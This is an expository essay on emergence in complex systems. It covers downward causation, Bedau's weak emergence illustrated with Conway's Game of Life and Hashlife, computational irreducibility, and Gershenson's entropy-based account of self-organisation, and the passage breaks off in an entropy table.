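# Emergence in complex systems and whether micro-level causes leave it any causal role

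## What it means for the parts to determine everything

In philosophy and the study of complex systems, emergence occurs when a whole has properties or patterns of behaviour that its parts do not have on their own. Common examples include flocks of birds, tornadoes, ant colonies, minds and traffic jams. A traffic jam consists only of cars. A driver who joins the back of one will say that the jam slowed her down, even though her car is now part of it.

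These two claims are hard to reconcile. Each car slows because the car in front of it slowed, and a complete record of the cars and their movements would explain every instance of braking. That seems to leave nothing for the jam itself to cause. The same doubt applies to many ordinary causes. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau lists a wave that demolishes a sandcastle and so dislodges a particular grain of sand, and a vortex in a draining bath that sets a speck of dust spinning. Philosophers call this downward causation, because a cause at the level of the whole has an effect at the level of the parts.

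The debate goes back to John Stuart Mill. In 1843, according to the encyclopedia article *Emergence*, he contrasted forces, whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, with chemical reactions, whose products have properties that none of the reactants had. G. H. Lewes introduced the word "emergent" for effects of the chemical kind in 1875, and the British emergentists, most notably C. D. Broad in 1925, held that some wholes have causal powers their parts do not have. The position lost its supporters after quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding and molecular biology explained much of what had seemed special about life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* dates the revival of interest to the 1970s, when researchers turned to natural and artificial non-linear complex systems.

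### Levels and supervenience

The micro level of a system is the level of its smallest relevant parts, such as cars in the study of traffic. The macro level is the level of the whole system or of large patterns in it. Which level is which depends on the inquiry. A cell is a whole when the question is how it arises from molecules, but a part when the question is how an organism arises from cells. A system can also have more than two levels. A micelle, for example, is a cluster of polymers, and each polymer is a chain of smaller molecules.

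The micro facts are the states and locations of those parts at a given time, and the rule by which they change. On a motorway, they include the position and speed of every car and the way each driver responds to the car ahead. Bedau also counts whatever enters or leaves an open system and, if the rule involves chance, the outcome of each chance event. For example, nobody could predict the state of a real road in an hour using only the cars on it now, because other cars will join from the slip roads.

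A macro property belongs to a whole or to a large pattern in it. Transparency, for example, is a property of a cup of water but not of any single molecule. Macro properties supervene on the micro facts if they cannot differ without some difference at the micro level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the idea with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original. But it may have a different price, and it is not by El Greco, because that depends on the painting's history. Similarly, two roads that match in the position and speed of every car cannot differ in whether there is a jam, although they can differ in what started it.

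Supervenience is a fairly weak relation. By the Wiedemann–Franz law, the electrical and thermal conductivity of a metal vary together, so each supervenes on the other, but it does not follow that either produces the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records a long-standing worry that supervenience may only indicate a relation of determination without being one. The word "cannot" in the definition may also mean either that the laws of nature rule out a macro difference without a micro difference or, more strongly, that such a thing is impossible whatever the laws. People who think that minds depend on brains through special laws can accept supervenience in the weaker sense, so shared use of the word often hides disagreement about how the macro level depends on the micro level.

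### Three theses that people run together

The statement that the parts determine everything can express at least three different theses.

Micro-determination is the thesis that the micro facts fix everything that happens at every level, or fix its probability if the rule involves chance. It applies both to a single moment and to change over time. The cars on the road now fix whether there is a jam now. Together with the drivers' habits and whatever arrives from outside, they also fix where the cars will be a minute later, and therefore what the jam will look like then.

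Causal closure is the thesis that every micro event that has a cause has a sufficient cause among earlier micro events. Philosophers usually state it for physical events in general. *Varieties of Causal Closure* explains both qualifications. The thesis covers only events that have a cause because some events, perhaps including the big bang, may have none. The cause has to be sufficient because a partial physical cause would leave room for something non-physical to supply the rest.

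The micro-only thesis is the stronger claim that only micro events cause anything. On this view, one car slows another, and "the jam slowed her down" is at best a loose way of describing that.

Fixing something and causing it are different relations, so micro-determination does not by itself establish a claim about causes. In many physical theories that count as deterministic, the laws and the state of the world at one time together fix the earlier states as well as the later ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out. Yet hardly anyone concludes from this that the present causes the past.

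Causal closure also does not entail the micro-only thesis, because a sufficient cause need not be the only one. If two bullets reach a man's heart at the same instant and either would have killed him, it would be odd to infer that one of them did nothing. Getting from closure to the micro-only thesis requires an extra premise that rules out a second cause at another level. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) lists the claim that every event has a complete physical explanation separately from the claim that one complete explanation rules out others. Jaegwon Kim's argument that micro causes leave no causal role for macro causes depends on this kind of exclusion premise.

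Yates (2009), in *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics*, describes a case that satisfies the usual statements of closure but still gives a non-physical property a causal role. Suppose that an object's physical property P brings about a non-physical property F at the same moment, and that P and F together cause a later physical event E. P suffices for F, and P with F suffices for E, so P suffices for E. E therefore has a sufficient physical cause, even though F also helps cause it.

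One can respond by strengthening the principle, and Yates (2024), in *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation*, does so by steps:

- The physical cause must be sufficient for the effect.
- Its physical properties must also supply all the powers needed to bring the effect about.
- Those powers must come from its basic physical properties, such as charge and mass.
- In addition, supplying powers must be the only causal work that properties do.

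In Yates's view, higher-level properties are left with no causal role only when the last condition is in place, and he argues that the way forces combine in elementary physics shows the resulting principle to be false. The 2009 case supports only a limited conclusion, because it involves a property that arises by laws over and above those of physics, and nobody thinks that traffic jams arise that way. It does show that the ordinary closure principle does not by itself entail the micro-only thesis.

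Causal fundamentalism is close to the micro-only thesis and often mistaken for it. This is Bedau's name for the view, which he finds in Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, that macro causal powers exist but micro causal powers wholly determine them. The philosopher Andreas Hüttemann describes something similar under the name "micro-causation". *What's Wrong With Microphysicalism?* (Schaffer 2008) quotes his definition, in which macro-causation "piggybacks on the causation of the micro-constituents". Because a derivative cause is still a cause, a causal fundamentalist can say that the jam slows cars but does so only because cars block other cars. A defender of the micro-only thesis agrees that cars block other cars but denies that the jam slows them.

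The main question is therefore whether micro-determination and causal closure together entail the micro-only thesis. If they do, anyone who accepts that the cars produce the jam can't strictly say that the jam delays anyone.

Some philosophers, including Hüttemann, object to micro-determination itself. For two particles that do not interact, the function that gives the energy of the whole (its Hamiltonian) is a sum, H = H₁ + H₂. One can calculate the whole from the two parts, but one can also calculate either part from the whole and the other part. Hüttemann concludes that parts and wholes determine each other. Schaffer is right to find this unconvincing. A similar equation relates the height of a flagpole to the length of its shadow, and the shadow does not determine the height. Lyre (2007), in *Is really something wrong with microphysicalism?*, adds that real wholes form through interactions,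 which the sum H₁ + H₂ leaves out.

Quantum entanglement is a more serious difficulty because an entangled whole can be in a definite state when its individual parts are not. Micro-determination may well fail for such systems if the micro facts include only the states of the separate parts. Models of flocks and traffic do not rely on entanglement, so the question about macro causes still applies to them.

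### Prediction and reduction

Micro-determination does not imply that anyone can predict what will happen. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position at one instant and could see the whole future, which has encouraged people to treat determinism and predictability as one idea. For human beings and other finite predictors, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two "simply not logically connected at all". In a chaotic system, a difference too small to measure grows until the forecast is wrong, even though the rule leaves nothing to chance. Conversely, a physicist can predict very accurately how much of a lump of radium will remain in a century, even though, on the standard view, each atom decays by chance. So the fact that traffic jams surprise people is not evidence that anything besides the cars is involved.

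Bedau distinguishes three kinds of reduction that need not go together. Reducing a thing means showing that it is nothing more than its parts in a certain arrangement, as a traffic jam is nothing more than cars at certain distances and speeds. Reducing its causal powers means showing that they consist in the powers of its parts. The jam's power to make people late, for example, is the power of individual cars to block one another. Reducing an explanation means showing that an account in terms of the parts can replace the account in terms of the whole without loss. Someone could accept that a jam and its causal powers reduce to the cars and their powers, and still doubt that a traffic engineer could learn what she needs to know about congestion from a history of each car's movements.

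Explanation can also succeed where the reduction of properties fails. A philosopher may refuse to identify heat with the average energy of molecules, arguing that heat takes different forms in different materials. She can still accept that, with enough computing power, someone could calculate how hot a gas is from the motion of its molecules and the laws that connect the two. Philosophers agree that any reduction requires supervenience but disagree about whether supervenience is enough.

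### Bedau's two hallmarks

Bedau organises the subject around what he calls two hallmarks of emergent phenomena: they depend on underlying processes, and they are autonomous from those processes. In *Weak Emergence* (1997) he described the dependence more strongly, writing that the underlying processes constitute and generate the phenomena.

Either hallmark would be unremarkable alone, but Bedau wrote that together they can make emergent phenomena look "flat-out inconsistent". He later compared the combination to something being both transparent and opaque. If a traffic jam is only cars, it is hard to see what could make it autonomous, and if it has something of its own, that seems to have come from nowhere.

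The conflict between dependence and autonomy is not yet a contradiction, because both words are vague. Dependence may mean composition, supervenience or causation. Autonomy may mean new causal powers, or only that an explanation in terms of the whole does not reduce to one in terms of the parts. Bedau treats any consistent pair of readings as a candidate notion of emergence, and he does not expect to find a single best one. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, describes a "bewildering variety" of accounts, many of them incompatible. Some readings resolve the conflict too easily. If autonomy means only that the whole has a kind of property its parts lack, every circle is autonomous from its points, since no point has a shape.

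### The Game of Life

Real traffic is a poor place to test these ideas, because nobody knows the exact rule that drivers follow. The mathematician John Conway devised a much simpler world in which the rule is known completely. His Game of Life takes place on an unbounded grid of square cells. Each cell is either alive or dead, and time advances in steps. A cell has eight neighbours, the cells that touch it along an edge or at a corner. One rule governs every cell at every step:

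- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

A vertical strip of three living cells sits on an otherwise empty grid. The top and bottom cells each have one living neighbour, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The dead cells immediately to its left and right each touch all three living cells, so they come alive. No other dead cell touches more than two, so the rest stay dead. The strip is now horizontal, and by the same reasoning the next step makes it vertical again. Players call this pattern a blinker, and it keeps alternating as long as nothing disturbs it.

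The glider is a pattern of five living cells that passes through four phases and then returns to its original shape one cell further along the diagonal. In the diagram, # marks a living cell.

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
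```

The glider is a pattern that moves across the grid, although the cells themselves stay in place and only switch between two states. After eight steps, it has no living cells in common with the glider at the start. Influence can spread by at most one cell per step, a limit players call the speed of light, and the glider travels at a quarter of that speed.

A glider gun is a larger configuration that repeatedly produces new gliders. The gun in Bedau's main example emits one every forty-six steps. Other guns have quite different arrangements of cells, and patterns called "eaters" destroy gliders that run into them. Conway proved that suitable arrangements of such patterns can carry out any computation, with streams of gliders as the signals.

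Micro-determination holds in the Game of Life by construction. The rule and the starting position fix the state of every cell at every later step, and with it the fate of every glider. Causal closure also holds, on the natural assumption that the previous states of a cell and its neighbours cause its next state. Gliders and guns do not appear in the rule. Bedau nevertheless says that a gun causes both the gliders that leave it and changes in the individual cells they cross. He concedes that this macro-level causation would be spurious if people needed to speak of guns and gliders only because the cell-by-cell story is too long for them to follow.

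## Weak emergence: derivable from the parts, but only by simulation

Some questions about the Game of Life can be answered without simulating every step. An undisturbed blinker, for example, will still be alternating after a million steps. For many other patterns, the only known way to find out what happens is to apply the rule repeatedly. Bedau bases his notion of weak emergence on this difference. He wants to give the macro level some autonomy while still holding that the micro level fully determines it.

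Weak emergence lies between nominal emergence, the broadest notion, and strong emergence, the most demanding. A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its smallest parts cannot, as with the transparency of water. Nearly every macro property qualifies, including those that philosophers call resultant because they follow easily from facts about the parts. For example, if all the points of a figure are equally far from one centre, it follows at once that the figure is a circle. A property is strongly emergent if it supervenes on the micro facts but has causal powers that do not reduce to micro-level ones.

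A weakly emergent property has no such extra powers. The micro facts explain everything about it, but only through a long and complicated derivation. A property therefore cannot be both weakly and strongly emergent, although one system could have properties of both kinds.

### The definition

Bedau first describes the kind of system he has in mind, which he calls locally reducible. It meets three conditions:

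- Every large object consists of nothing but small objects in some arrangement.
- Every macro property consists in the small objects having certain properties and standing in certain relations.
- An explicit rule gives the next state of each small object from its own current state and the current states of its neighbours.

The Game of Life is one such system, and causal fundamentalism holds in all of them by construction. Under the third condition, a part's behaviour depends on its surroundings. A living cell alone on the grid always dies at the next step, so studying a cell in isolation reveals little about how cells behave inside a glider.

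One can always derive the later macro facts from the micro facts by simulation, which means working out the state of every part one step at a time and checking at each step whether the macro property is present. Bedau applies the term "simulation" to real systems as well as computer models. Traffic on a real road simulates itself in a trivial sense, because it goes through the same process as each driver reacts to the car ahead.

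A short-cut derivation reaches the answer without working through the states in between. If air resistance is negligible, a dropped stone falls ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Calculating how far it falls in ten seconds takes no more work than calculating how far it falls in one, whereas the work of a simulation grows with the length of time it covers.

Under the 2002 definition, a nominally emergent property P of a locally reducible system S is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from all the micro facts about S, but only by simulation. The first half of the condition excludes strong emergence, and the second half excludes resultant properties.

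The 1997 version is nearly the same. In it, Bedau speaks of deriving a macro state from the system's rule and its "external conditions", a term that covers the starting state and the arrivals, departures and chance outcomes that also count as micro facts. A Macro state of a real road can therefore count as derivable even though nobody could know all of these conditions in advance.

### Five rules on one grid

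Bedau illustrates the definition with five rules for the same grid of cells. Under every rule, each cell has the same eight neighbours, and the grid's starting state determines all its later states.

| Rule | A dead cell comes alive | A living cell survives | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Life | always | always | every cell is alive after one step |
| Spreading Life | if at least one neighbour is alive | always | life spreads one cell per step in all directions |
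| Game of Life | if exactly three neighbours are alive | if two or three neighbours are alive | none |
| 3-3 Life | if exactly three neighbours are alive | if exactly three neighbours are alive | quick collapse to a few small, still or repeating patterns |
| 2-2 Life | if exactly two neighbours are alive | if exactly two neighbours are alive | a chaotic mass that keeps spreading |

All Life and Spreading Life have short cuts for everything. Under Spreading Life, a cell is alive after t steps if some living cell lay within t cells of it at the start, counting a diagonal move as one. The difference from the Game of Life is clearest when both rules start from the same pattern. The R pentomino consists of five living cells in a shape a little like the letter r:

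```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

After t steps of Spreading Life, these five cells have become a square with sides of 2t + 3 cells, missing every corner except the top right, as well as the cell just above the bottom right corner. That leaves (2t + 3)² − 4 living cells. After 1,103 steps there are 4,879,677, which takes a minute to calculate by hand.

Nobody knows a comparable formula for the R pentomino in the Game of Life. It spreads irregularly, throws off gliders and leaves debris that later activity often destroys. Bedau says the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. He reports that after 1,103 steps it settles into a 51-by-109-cell region of blinkers and still lifes (patterns that never change, such as a two-by-two block of living cells).

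That description leaves out the gliders. According to LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*, the final pattern has 116 living cells and includes six gliders, the first of which appeared at step 69. The gliders contain 30 of those cells and keep moving away forever. Runestone Academy's *Conway's Conjecture* explains that the state is final in the sense that the gliders will never collide with anything. The pattern therefore keeps spreading over a larger area after its number of living cells stops growing. Bedau's claim holds because he defines growth by the number of living cells. In his sense, a pattern grows indefinitely if, for any number one picks, it will at some time have more living cells than that.

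To prove that growth has stopped, someone has to simulate the 1,103 steps, recognise the patterns that remain and reason that none will disturb another. Bill Gosper, the programmer whose team found the first glider gun, describes the same combination of methods in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984). He considers a possible "puffer train", a pattern that travels for ever and leaves permanent debris behind it. The front of his pattern moved regularly from the start, but the debris kept interacting and might have caught up with the front and destroyed it. It took some 2,000 steps for the debris to become regular enough for a proof that the pattern would go on for ever. Other candidates had run for several hundred steps and then fallen apart. A simulation alone seldom settles a question about the whole future, so "only by simulation" has to mean that every derivation includes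 a simulation.

After a little experience, one can confidently forecast the general outcome of the last two rules in the table, 3-3 Life and 2-2 Life, but to learn exactly which cells will be alive one still has to run them. Bedau started three of the rules from the same random arrangement, a square of 50 by 50 cells with 30 per cent alive. The Game of Life took more than 700 steps to settle. 3-3 Life had collapsed by step 14 to six small repeating patterns and one still life. In 2-2 Life, a disorderly mass that Bedau calls slime had more than quadrupled in size by step 100 and was still spreading. Other starting arrangements gave the same kind of result under 3-3 Life and, unless they had too few living cells to get going, under 2-2 Life.

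Bedau holds that even the absence of indefinite growth in 3-3 Life is weakly emergent. One can predict it from the general law that patterns collapse, but people learned that law by watching many runs. Bedau requires a derivation to be an exact inference from the micro facts, so it cannot use an observed regularity as a step. This is reasonable as long as nobody can prove the law from the rule of 3-3 Life. A short proof that nothing in 3-3 Life grows forever would show that the absence of indefinite growth was never weakly emergent.

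### Faster calculators and better mathematicians

That last possibility arises because Bedau takes his definition to concern which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Discovering a shortcut would therefore show that a phenomenon had never been weakly emergent, even if people had believed it was.

For the same reason, the limits of human brains and present-day computers do not matter. Bedau imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator", named after Laplace's all-knowing intelligence, that calculates without error and many orders of magnitude faster than any person. It could report the fate of the R pentomino seemingly instantly, but only by applying the rule 1,103 times, as anyone else must. Bedau concludes that the need to simulate is a formal fact about derivations and applies to any possible reasoner.

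This objectivity makes claims of weak emergence hard to establish. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that one can derive the R pentomino's fate only by simulation, and that there may be no such proof. His evidence is that many people have studied the Game of Life without finding a shortcut. This is good evidence but not proof, so most claims that something is weakly emergent are well-supported conjectures.

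A further difficulty is that any single answer can be written down in one line, such as the table entry "R pentomino: stops growing at step 1,103". Somebody had to run the simulation to fill in the table, and a sensible reading of the definition excludes derivations that have the answer built in. The cleanest way to exclude them is to consider a whole family of questions, such as the state of a pattern after t steps for every t, and ask how the work grows with t. In 1997 Bedau endorsed a criterion of this kind from work on chaos, in which the effort is roughly proportional to how far ahead one wants to predict.

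Bedau also accepts that weak emergence has no sharp boundary. In the central cases, only a finite, feasible simulation will give the answer. A weaker variety covers properties that we could in principle derive without simulation, but can in practice derive only by simulation. In a stronger variety, only a simulation would give the answer, but it would be infeasible or infinitely long.

Whether a property is weakly emergent can also depend on the starting position. One of Bedau's examples is the property of producing, within 100 steps, a glider that survives for at least twelve steps. It is obvious that an empty grid lacks this property and that a grid with a single glider has it, but for most random arrangements one has to run the simulation to find out. Of the two random arrangements Bedau shows, one was producing a glider by step 26 and the other had produced none by step 115.

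### Hashlife

Gosper's 1984 paper also contains an algorithm, now known as Hashlife, that can run the Game of Life far faster than one step at a time. It seems to be the kind of shortcut that Bedau says does not exist.

Hashlife divides the grid into square blocks whose sides are powers of two. Cells outside a block can influence it, but their influence travels inwards by only one cell per step, so the block's contents alone determine the future of its centre for a while. For a four-by-four block, the algorithm applies the rule directly to find the central two-by-two square one step later. For an eight-by-eight block, it does this for nine overlapping four-by-four blocks. It then regroups the nine results into four four-by-four blocks and repeats the procedure, which gives the central four-by-four square two steps later. Doubling the block's width doubles the number of steps covered.

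The algorithm saves time by storing each distinct block once, with its result, and looking up that result whenever the block reappears anywhere in space or time. An empty grid with sides of 2³² cells takes only 33 stored blocks, one for each size. When Gosper ran his puffer train for several million steps, the simulation's speed doubled every two or three minutes after the initial explosion settled down. Dr. Dobb's describes later runs of trillions of steps.

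For a puffer train that has become regular, the work does not grow in proportion to the time covered, so its state a trillion steps later is not weakly emergent under the criterion of growing effort. This is the right result, since a person with a pencil could also extrapolate a regular pattern. Hashlife helps much less while a pattern is still doing new things, because it has to compute each new block before it can reuse it. Gosper thought that there was "probably no way to settle such questions except by experiment". Small blocks do recur even in disorder, so the algorithm saves some work almost everywhere. The definition is therefore too strict if it is read literally, as requiring a derivation to reproduce every event. It is still defensible to claim that for some patterns no method reduces the work by much, which again makes weak emergence a matter of degree.

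### Predictable summaries of unpredictable systems

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no calculation can find its future state with significantly less work than simulating it step by step. Bedau equates this with weak emergence, but *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, gives a reason to distinguish them.

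They studied the simplest cellular automata, in which the cells form a single row. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its two immediate neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind, which Wolfram numbered. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grainings, which group several cells into one block and keep only some of the information about it. A coarse-graining C works if a second rule governs the blocks on its own. In symbols, where f is the original rule, g is the rule for blocks and each block contains N cells:

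C(fᴺᵗ(a)) = gᵗ(C(a)) for every starting row a and every t

Running the detailed system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising its initial state and then running the summary. They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules.

Their best example is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as on only if all three cells were on. Under rule 146, three neighbouring cells can all be on only if those three and the cell on either side were on one step earlier, so solid stretches can only shrink. The blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays on only if it and both its neighbours were on. To find out whether a block will be on after 300 steps, we can therefore check whether the 603 cells centred on it were all on at the start, without simulating the steps in between.

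The example has a gap, because nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof only for rule 110, and the predictable summary they found for it is trivial. It records whether a given block has the sequence off-on-off-on-off, which can occur in the starting row but never arises later, so the answer is always "no" after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that one can construct a less trivial case by putting an irreducible rule and a simple one side by side in the same cells and then ignoring the irreducible one.

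Still, a system can be irreducible in its details and have macro properties that are easy to derive. Weak emergence therefore belongs to particular macro properties, as Bedau's definition implies, and one cannot infer it from the irreducibility of the whole system.

In *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, Thorén and Gerlee (2010) object that the systems people most want to call emergent behave regularly at the macro level, and a macro regularity is itself a short cut. An observer who knows that a glider is on a clear path can say, without simulating anything, that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal. If short cuts rule out weak emergence, the definition seems to apply only where the macro level has no order, as in chaotic systems.

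Thorén and Gerlee themselves suggest a reply. A person who uses a macro law to predict one macro state from another has not derived the law from the micro rule, and deriving it may require simulation. This reply helps in some cases, but not with the lone glider, whose law of motion follows from four steps of the rule and the fact that the pattern then repeats. Simulation is needed to find out whether a random arrangement will produce a glider. Gliders are therefore useful for building computers because they move reliably, but that motion is not what makes their appearance weakly emergent.

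### Properties that no general method can derive

Some macro properties of the Game of Life are harder still to derive because they are undecidable, meaning that no general method can determine them for every pattern. Patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so for any computer program one can build a pattern that settles down if the program eventually stops and never settles if it runs forever. A general method for determining whether a pattern will settle could therefore also determine whether any program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs, so no such method exists for patterns either.

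If a pattern is going to settle, a long enough simulation will eventually show it. If it is not, the simulation may run forever without reaching a point at which anyone can be sure. A special argument may resolve particular cases, as one did for Gosper's puffer train, but no list of sound axioms can prove every case. If one could, a person could run any pattern while searching for a proof that it never settles, and either the run or the search would always give an answer.

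Mile Gu and colleagues made a similar argument about the Ising model of magnetism in *More Really Is Different* (2009). In this model, each site of a lattice points up or down and interacts with nearby sites. Gu and colleagues considered infinite lattices with a repeating pattern of interactions, where the lowest-energy arrangement can encode the history of a cellular automaton. They proved that, as a result, no general method can work out certain large-scale properties of such lattices from a description of the interactions. The proof depends on the lattice being infinite, because one could check every arrangement of a finite lattice given enough time.

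These cases fit awkwardly into Bedau's definition, which requires that a weakly emergent property be derivable from the micro facts. If a pattern never settles, there may be no finite derivation of that fact, and at best it falls under his stronger variety, which involves infinite simulations. The rule and the starting position still determine whether the pattern settles. So even when no method exists for deriving a macro fact, that is no evidence that anything besides the cells helped to produce it.

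### Whether the word explains anything

In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people offer emergence as an explanation when it is only a label. If we call intelligence an emergent product of neurons, we can predict nothing more than if we call it a product of neurons. He proposed testing such statements by deleting the word "emergent", or replacing it with "magical", and seeing whether they lose any content.

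The complaint is fair to much ordinary use of the word. Bedau's definition does not turn the label into an explanation, but it does give it content. Someone who calls the end of the R pentomino's growth weakly emergent claims that the cells and their rule account for it completely, and that it can be derived only by simulation. Either claim could be false, and replacing "weakly emergent" with "magical" would contradict the first.

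The explanation has to come from elsewhere, as another of Bedau's examples shows. Norman Packard built a computer model in which simple agents move around a grid, gather resources, reproduce and pass on genes that govern their behaviour. Bedau and a colleague gave each agent an extra gene that set its own mutation rate. They expected natural selection to favour an intermediate rate, because a population with too little mutation gets stuck with its existing strategies, and one with too much keeps losing its good ones. In the simulations, mutation rates fell to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the range where the transition between these two conditions had occurred in earlier runs. At step 333,333 of one run, they scrambled all the genes for behaviour, so the population had to start learning again. The mutation rate rose sharply, then fell as the agents recovered.

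Bedau calls this pattern weakly emergent, but the balance between keeping old strategies and trying new ones explains it, and the scrambling experiment tests that explanation. The label adds only that no one could have derived the pattern from the model's rules without running the model. Bedau largely agrees, since he regards weak emergence as "the rule rather than the exception", accepts that even a knife's power to slice bread may be an instance, and leaves it to scientists to pick out the interesting cases.

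### Whether randomness should count

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that this tolerance goes too far. A cellular automaton can pass through a series of random-looking states, the last of which may be derivable only by simulation. That state would then be weakly emergent, even though it has no pattern anyone would want to explain. Berenstain therefore also requires the macro state to be algorithmically compressible.

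A state is compressible if some description of it is shorter than a list of all its cells. Listing a grid of 12 by 12 cells takes 144 bits, one for each cell. If only 28 of the cells are black, as in Berenstain's example, a shorter description exists. Berenstain puts its length at 29 bits, which is too low, because identifying just one of the 144 cells takes about seven bits. An efficient code would take roughly 100 bits. A completely random grid has no shorter description, and the amendment is supposed to exclude only such grids.

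The amended definition still admits most of the disorder that Berenstain wants to keep out. Berenstain adopts the standard measure of compressibility, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the state. Bedau's figures include a mass of slime that grew in 2-2 Life from 30 living cells in a square of 10 by 10. After 50 steps it could have spread over as many as 12,100 cells. The slime looks like noise, but it is highly compressible because it can be reproduced by a very short program that lists the 100 cells of the original square and applies the rule 50 times. Thorén and Gerlee mention the same weakness in another setting, where the measure assigns low complexity to any intricate object that a simple rule can generate.

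Berenstain could respond by counting only descriptions that do not themselves involve a simulation. "Eight blocks, four blinkers and six gliders at these positions" would count, but the recipe for the slime would not. The amendment would then pick out states that have a recognisable structure. It would also differ from Bedau's condition, since it concerns how easily one can describe a state after reaching it rather than how hard the state is to reach from the micro facts.

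### Whether weak emergence is only about knowledge

The most serious objection is that facts about derivation are facts about what people can know, since derivations are something reasoners carry out. Bedau agrees that weakly emergent phenomena and their causal powers reduce to the micro level. Wilson reserves the term "metaphysical emergence" for things that depend on their parts but are distinct from them and make a causal difference of their own. According to Berenstain's account of the dispute, Wilson thinks that by this standard Bedau's condition concerns only knowledge.

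In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) rejects this conclusion. He argues that attributions of weak emergence describe a real network of micro causes, so tangled that any complete and accurate explanation has to follow it link by link, which he calls "crawling the causal web". He denies that these attributions merely reflect ignorance of some simpler explanation or depend on what people happen to find complicated.

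Berenstain defends him with examples from mathematics. Georg Cantor proved that one cannot pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, and nobody thinks a cleverer person could. Similarly, an irrational number is often defined as one that nobody can write as a ratio of whole numbers, and this definition describes the number even though it mentions writing. Berenstain argues that when a limit holds for every possible reasoner, the best explanation is that something in the world imposes it.

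These examples show that a limit on derivation can be objective, but not that it brings any causal autonomy. The square root of two is irrational whatever anyone knows, but its irrationality gives it no causal power. Similarly, it may be an objective fact that the only way to find the fate of the R pentomino is to simulate it, even though every change in every cell is due to the cells around it. A defender of the micro-only thesis can accept all of this. Bedau concedes that the need to simulate is not enough to make macro causation genuine, so his case for macro causes depends on the further claim that some macro patterns would have had the same effects even if their micro details had been different.

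## Self-organisation and emergence as information: Gershenson's account

A second tradition in the study of emergence goes back to 1947, when the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used "self-organising" to describe deterministic machines that could change their own organisation. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) notes a few nineteenth-century uses of the term, mainly about societies, but Ashby gave it its modern sense.

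In his 1962 paper *Principles of the self-organizing system*, W. Ross Ashby argued that, strictly speaking, nothing organises itself. The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the argument in his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. By a system's organisation, Ashby meant the rule that takes its present state to its next state. If the rule seems to change as the state changes, the true rule is a longer one that covers all the states and stays the same. If something outside the system changes the rule, the system has not organised itself. If that outside influence is counted as part of the system, a single unchanging rule again covers all the states.

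Ashby thought that almost every system organises itself in a looser sense. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that a system approaches from many starting points and then does not leave. For example, a pendulum with friction ends up hanging still however hard someone pushes it. If we call the attractor "organised", we can say that the system organises itself by moving towards it. Ashby, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web, took this seriously because a system that settles goes from many possible states to few, and so performs a kind of selection. Shalizi points out that some chaotic systems never settle and wander through nearly all their possible states.

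The computer scientist Carlos Gershenson accepts that almost anything can be called self-organising and asks when the label is useful. In *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024), a review published in *npj Complexity* in 2025, he offers a notion of the term rather than a definition. One can describe a system as self-organising when its elements interact to produce a global function or behaviour. In a flock, for example, each bird adjusts to its neighbours and no bird directs the rest. Gershenson contrasts such systems with those in which a few elements control the others and those in which each element does its share of a task without interacting.

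Describing a system as self-organising is useful for relating what individuals do to a global pattern. It helps in studying how social norms arise from people's interactions and then influence those people, but it adds nothing for someone who only wants to know the population's average height. Gershenson concludes that self-organisation is "a way of describing systems" and not a property they have by themselves. He borrows an illustration from the management theorist Stafford Beer. Ice cream that warms up after leaving the freezer loses order from a physicist's point of view, but approaches the temperature and consistency at which people like to eat it.

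### One system, described in three ways

Choosing a purpose is one way in which an observer affects the verdict. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, a conference paper from 2003, show that the choice of macro states matters even when everyone agrees on how to measure order. They use entropy, and *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* confirms that physicists generally regard self-organisation as a fall in entropy in an open system. The entropy of a set of possible states with probabilities p is

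H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a system's state. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely states have two bits, and a state that is certain has none.

Gershenson and Heylighen imagine a system with four micro states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. Their probabilities are initially 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, and later 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. An observer may record the micro state or group the states in pairs. Grouping by letter gives the macro states A (a1 or a2) and B (b1 or b2). Grouping by number gives A′ (a1 or b1) and B′ (a2 or b2). The probability of a macro state is the sum of its members' probabilities.

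| Description | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro states | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.72 | 1.97 |
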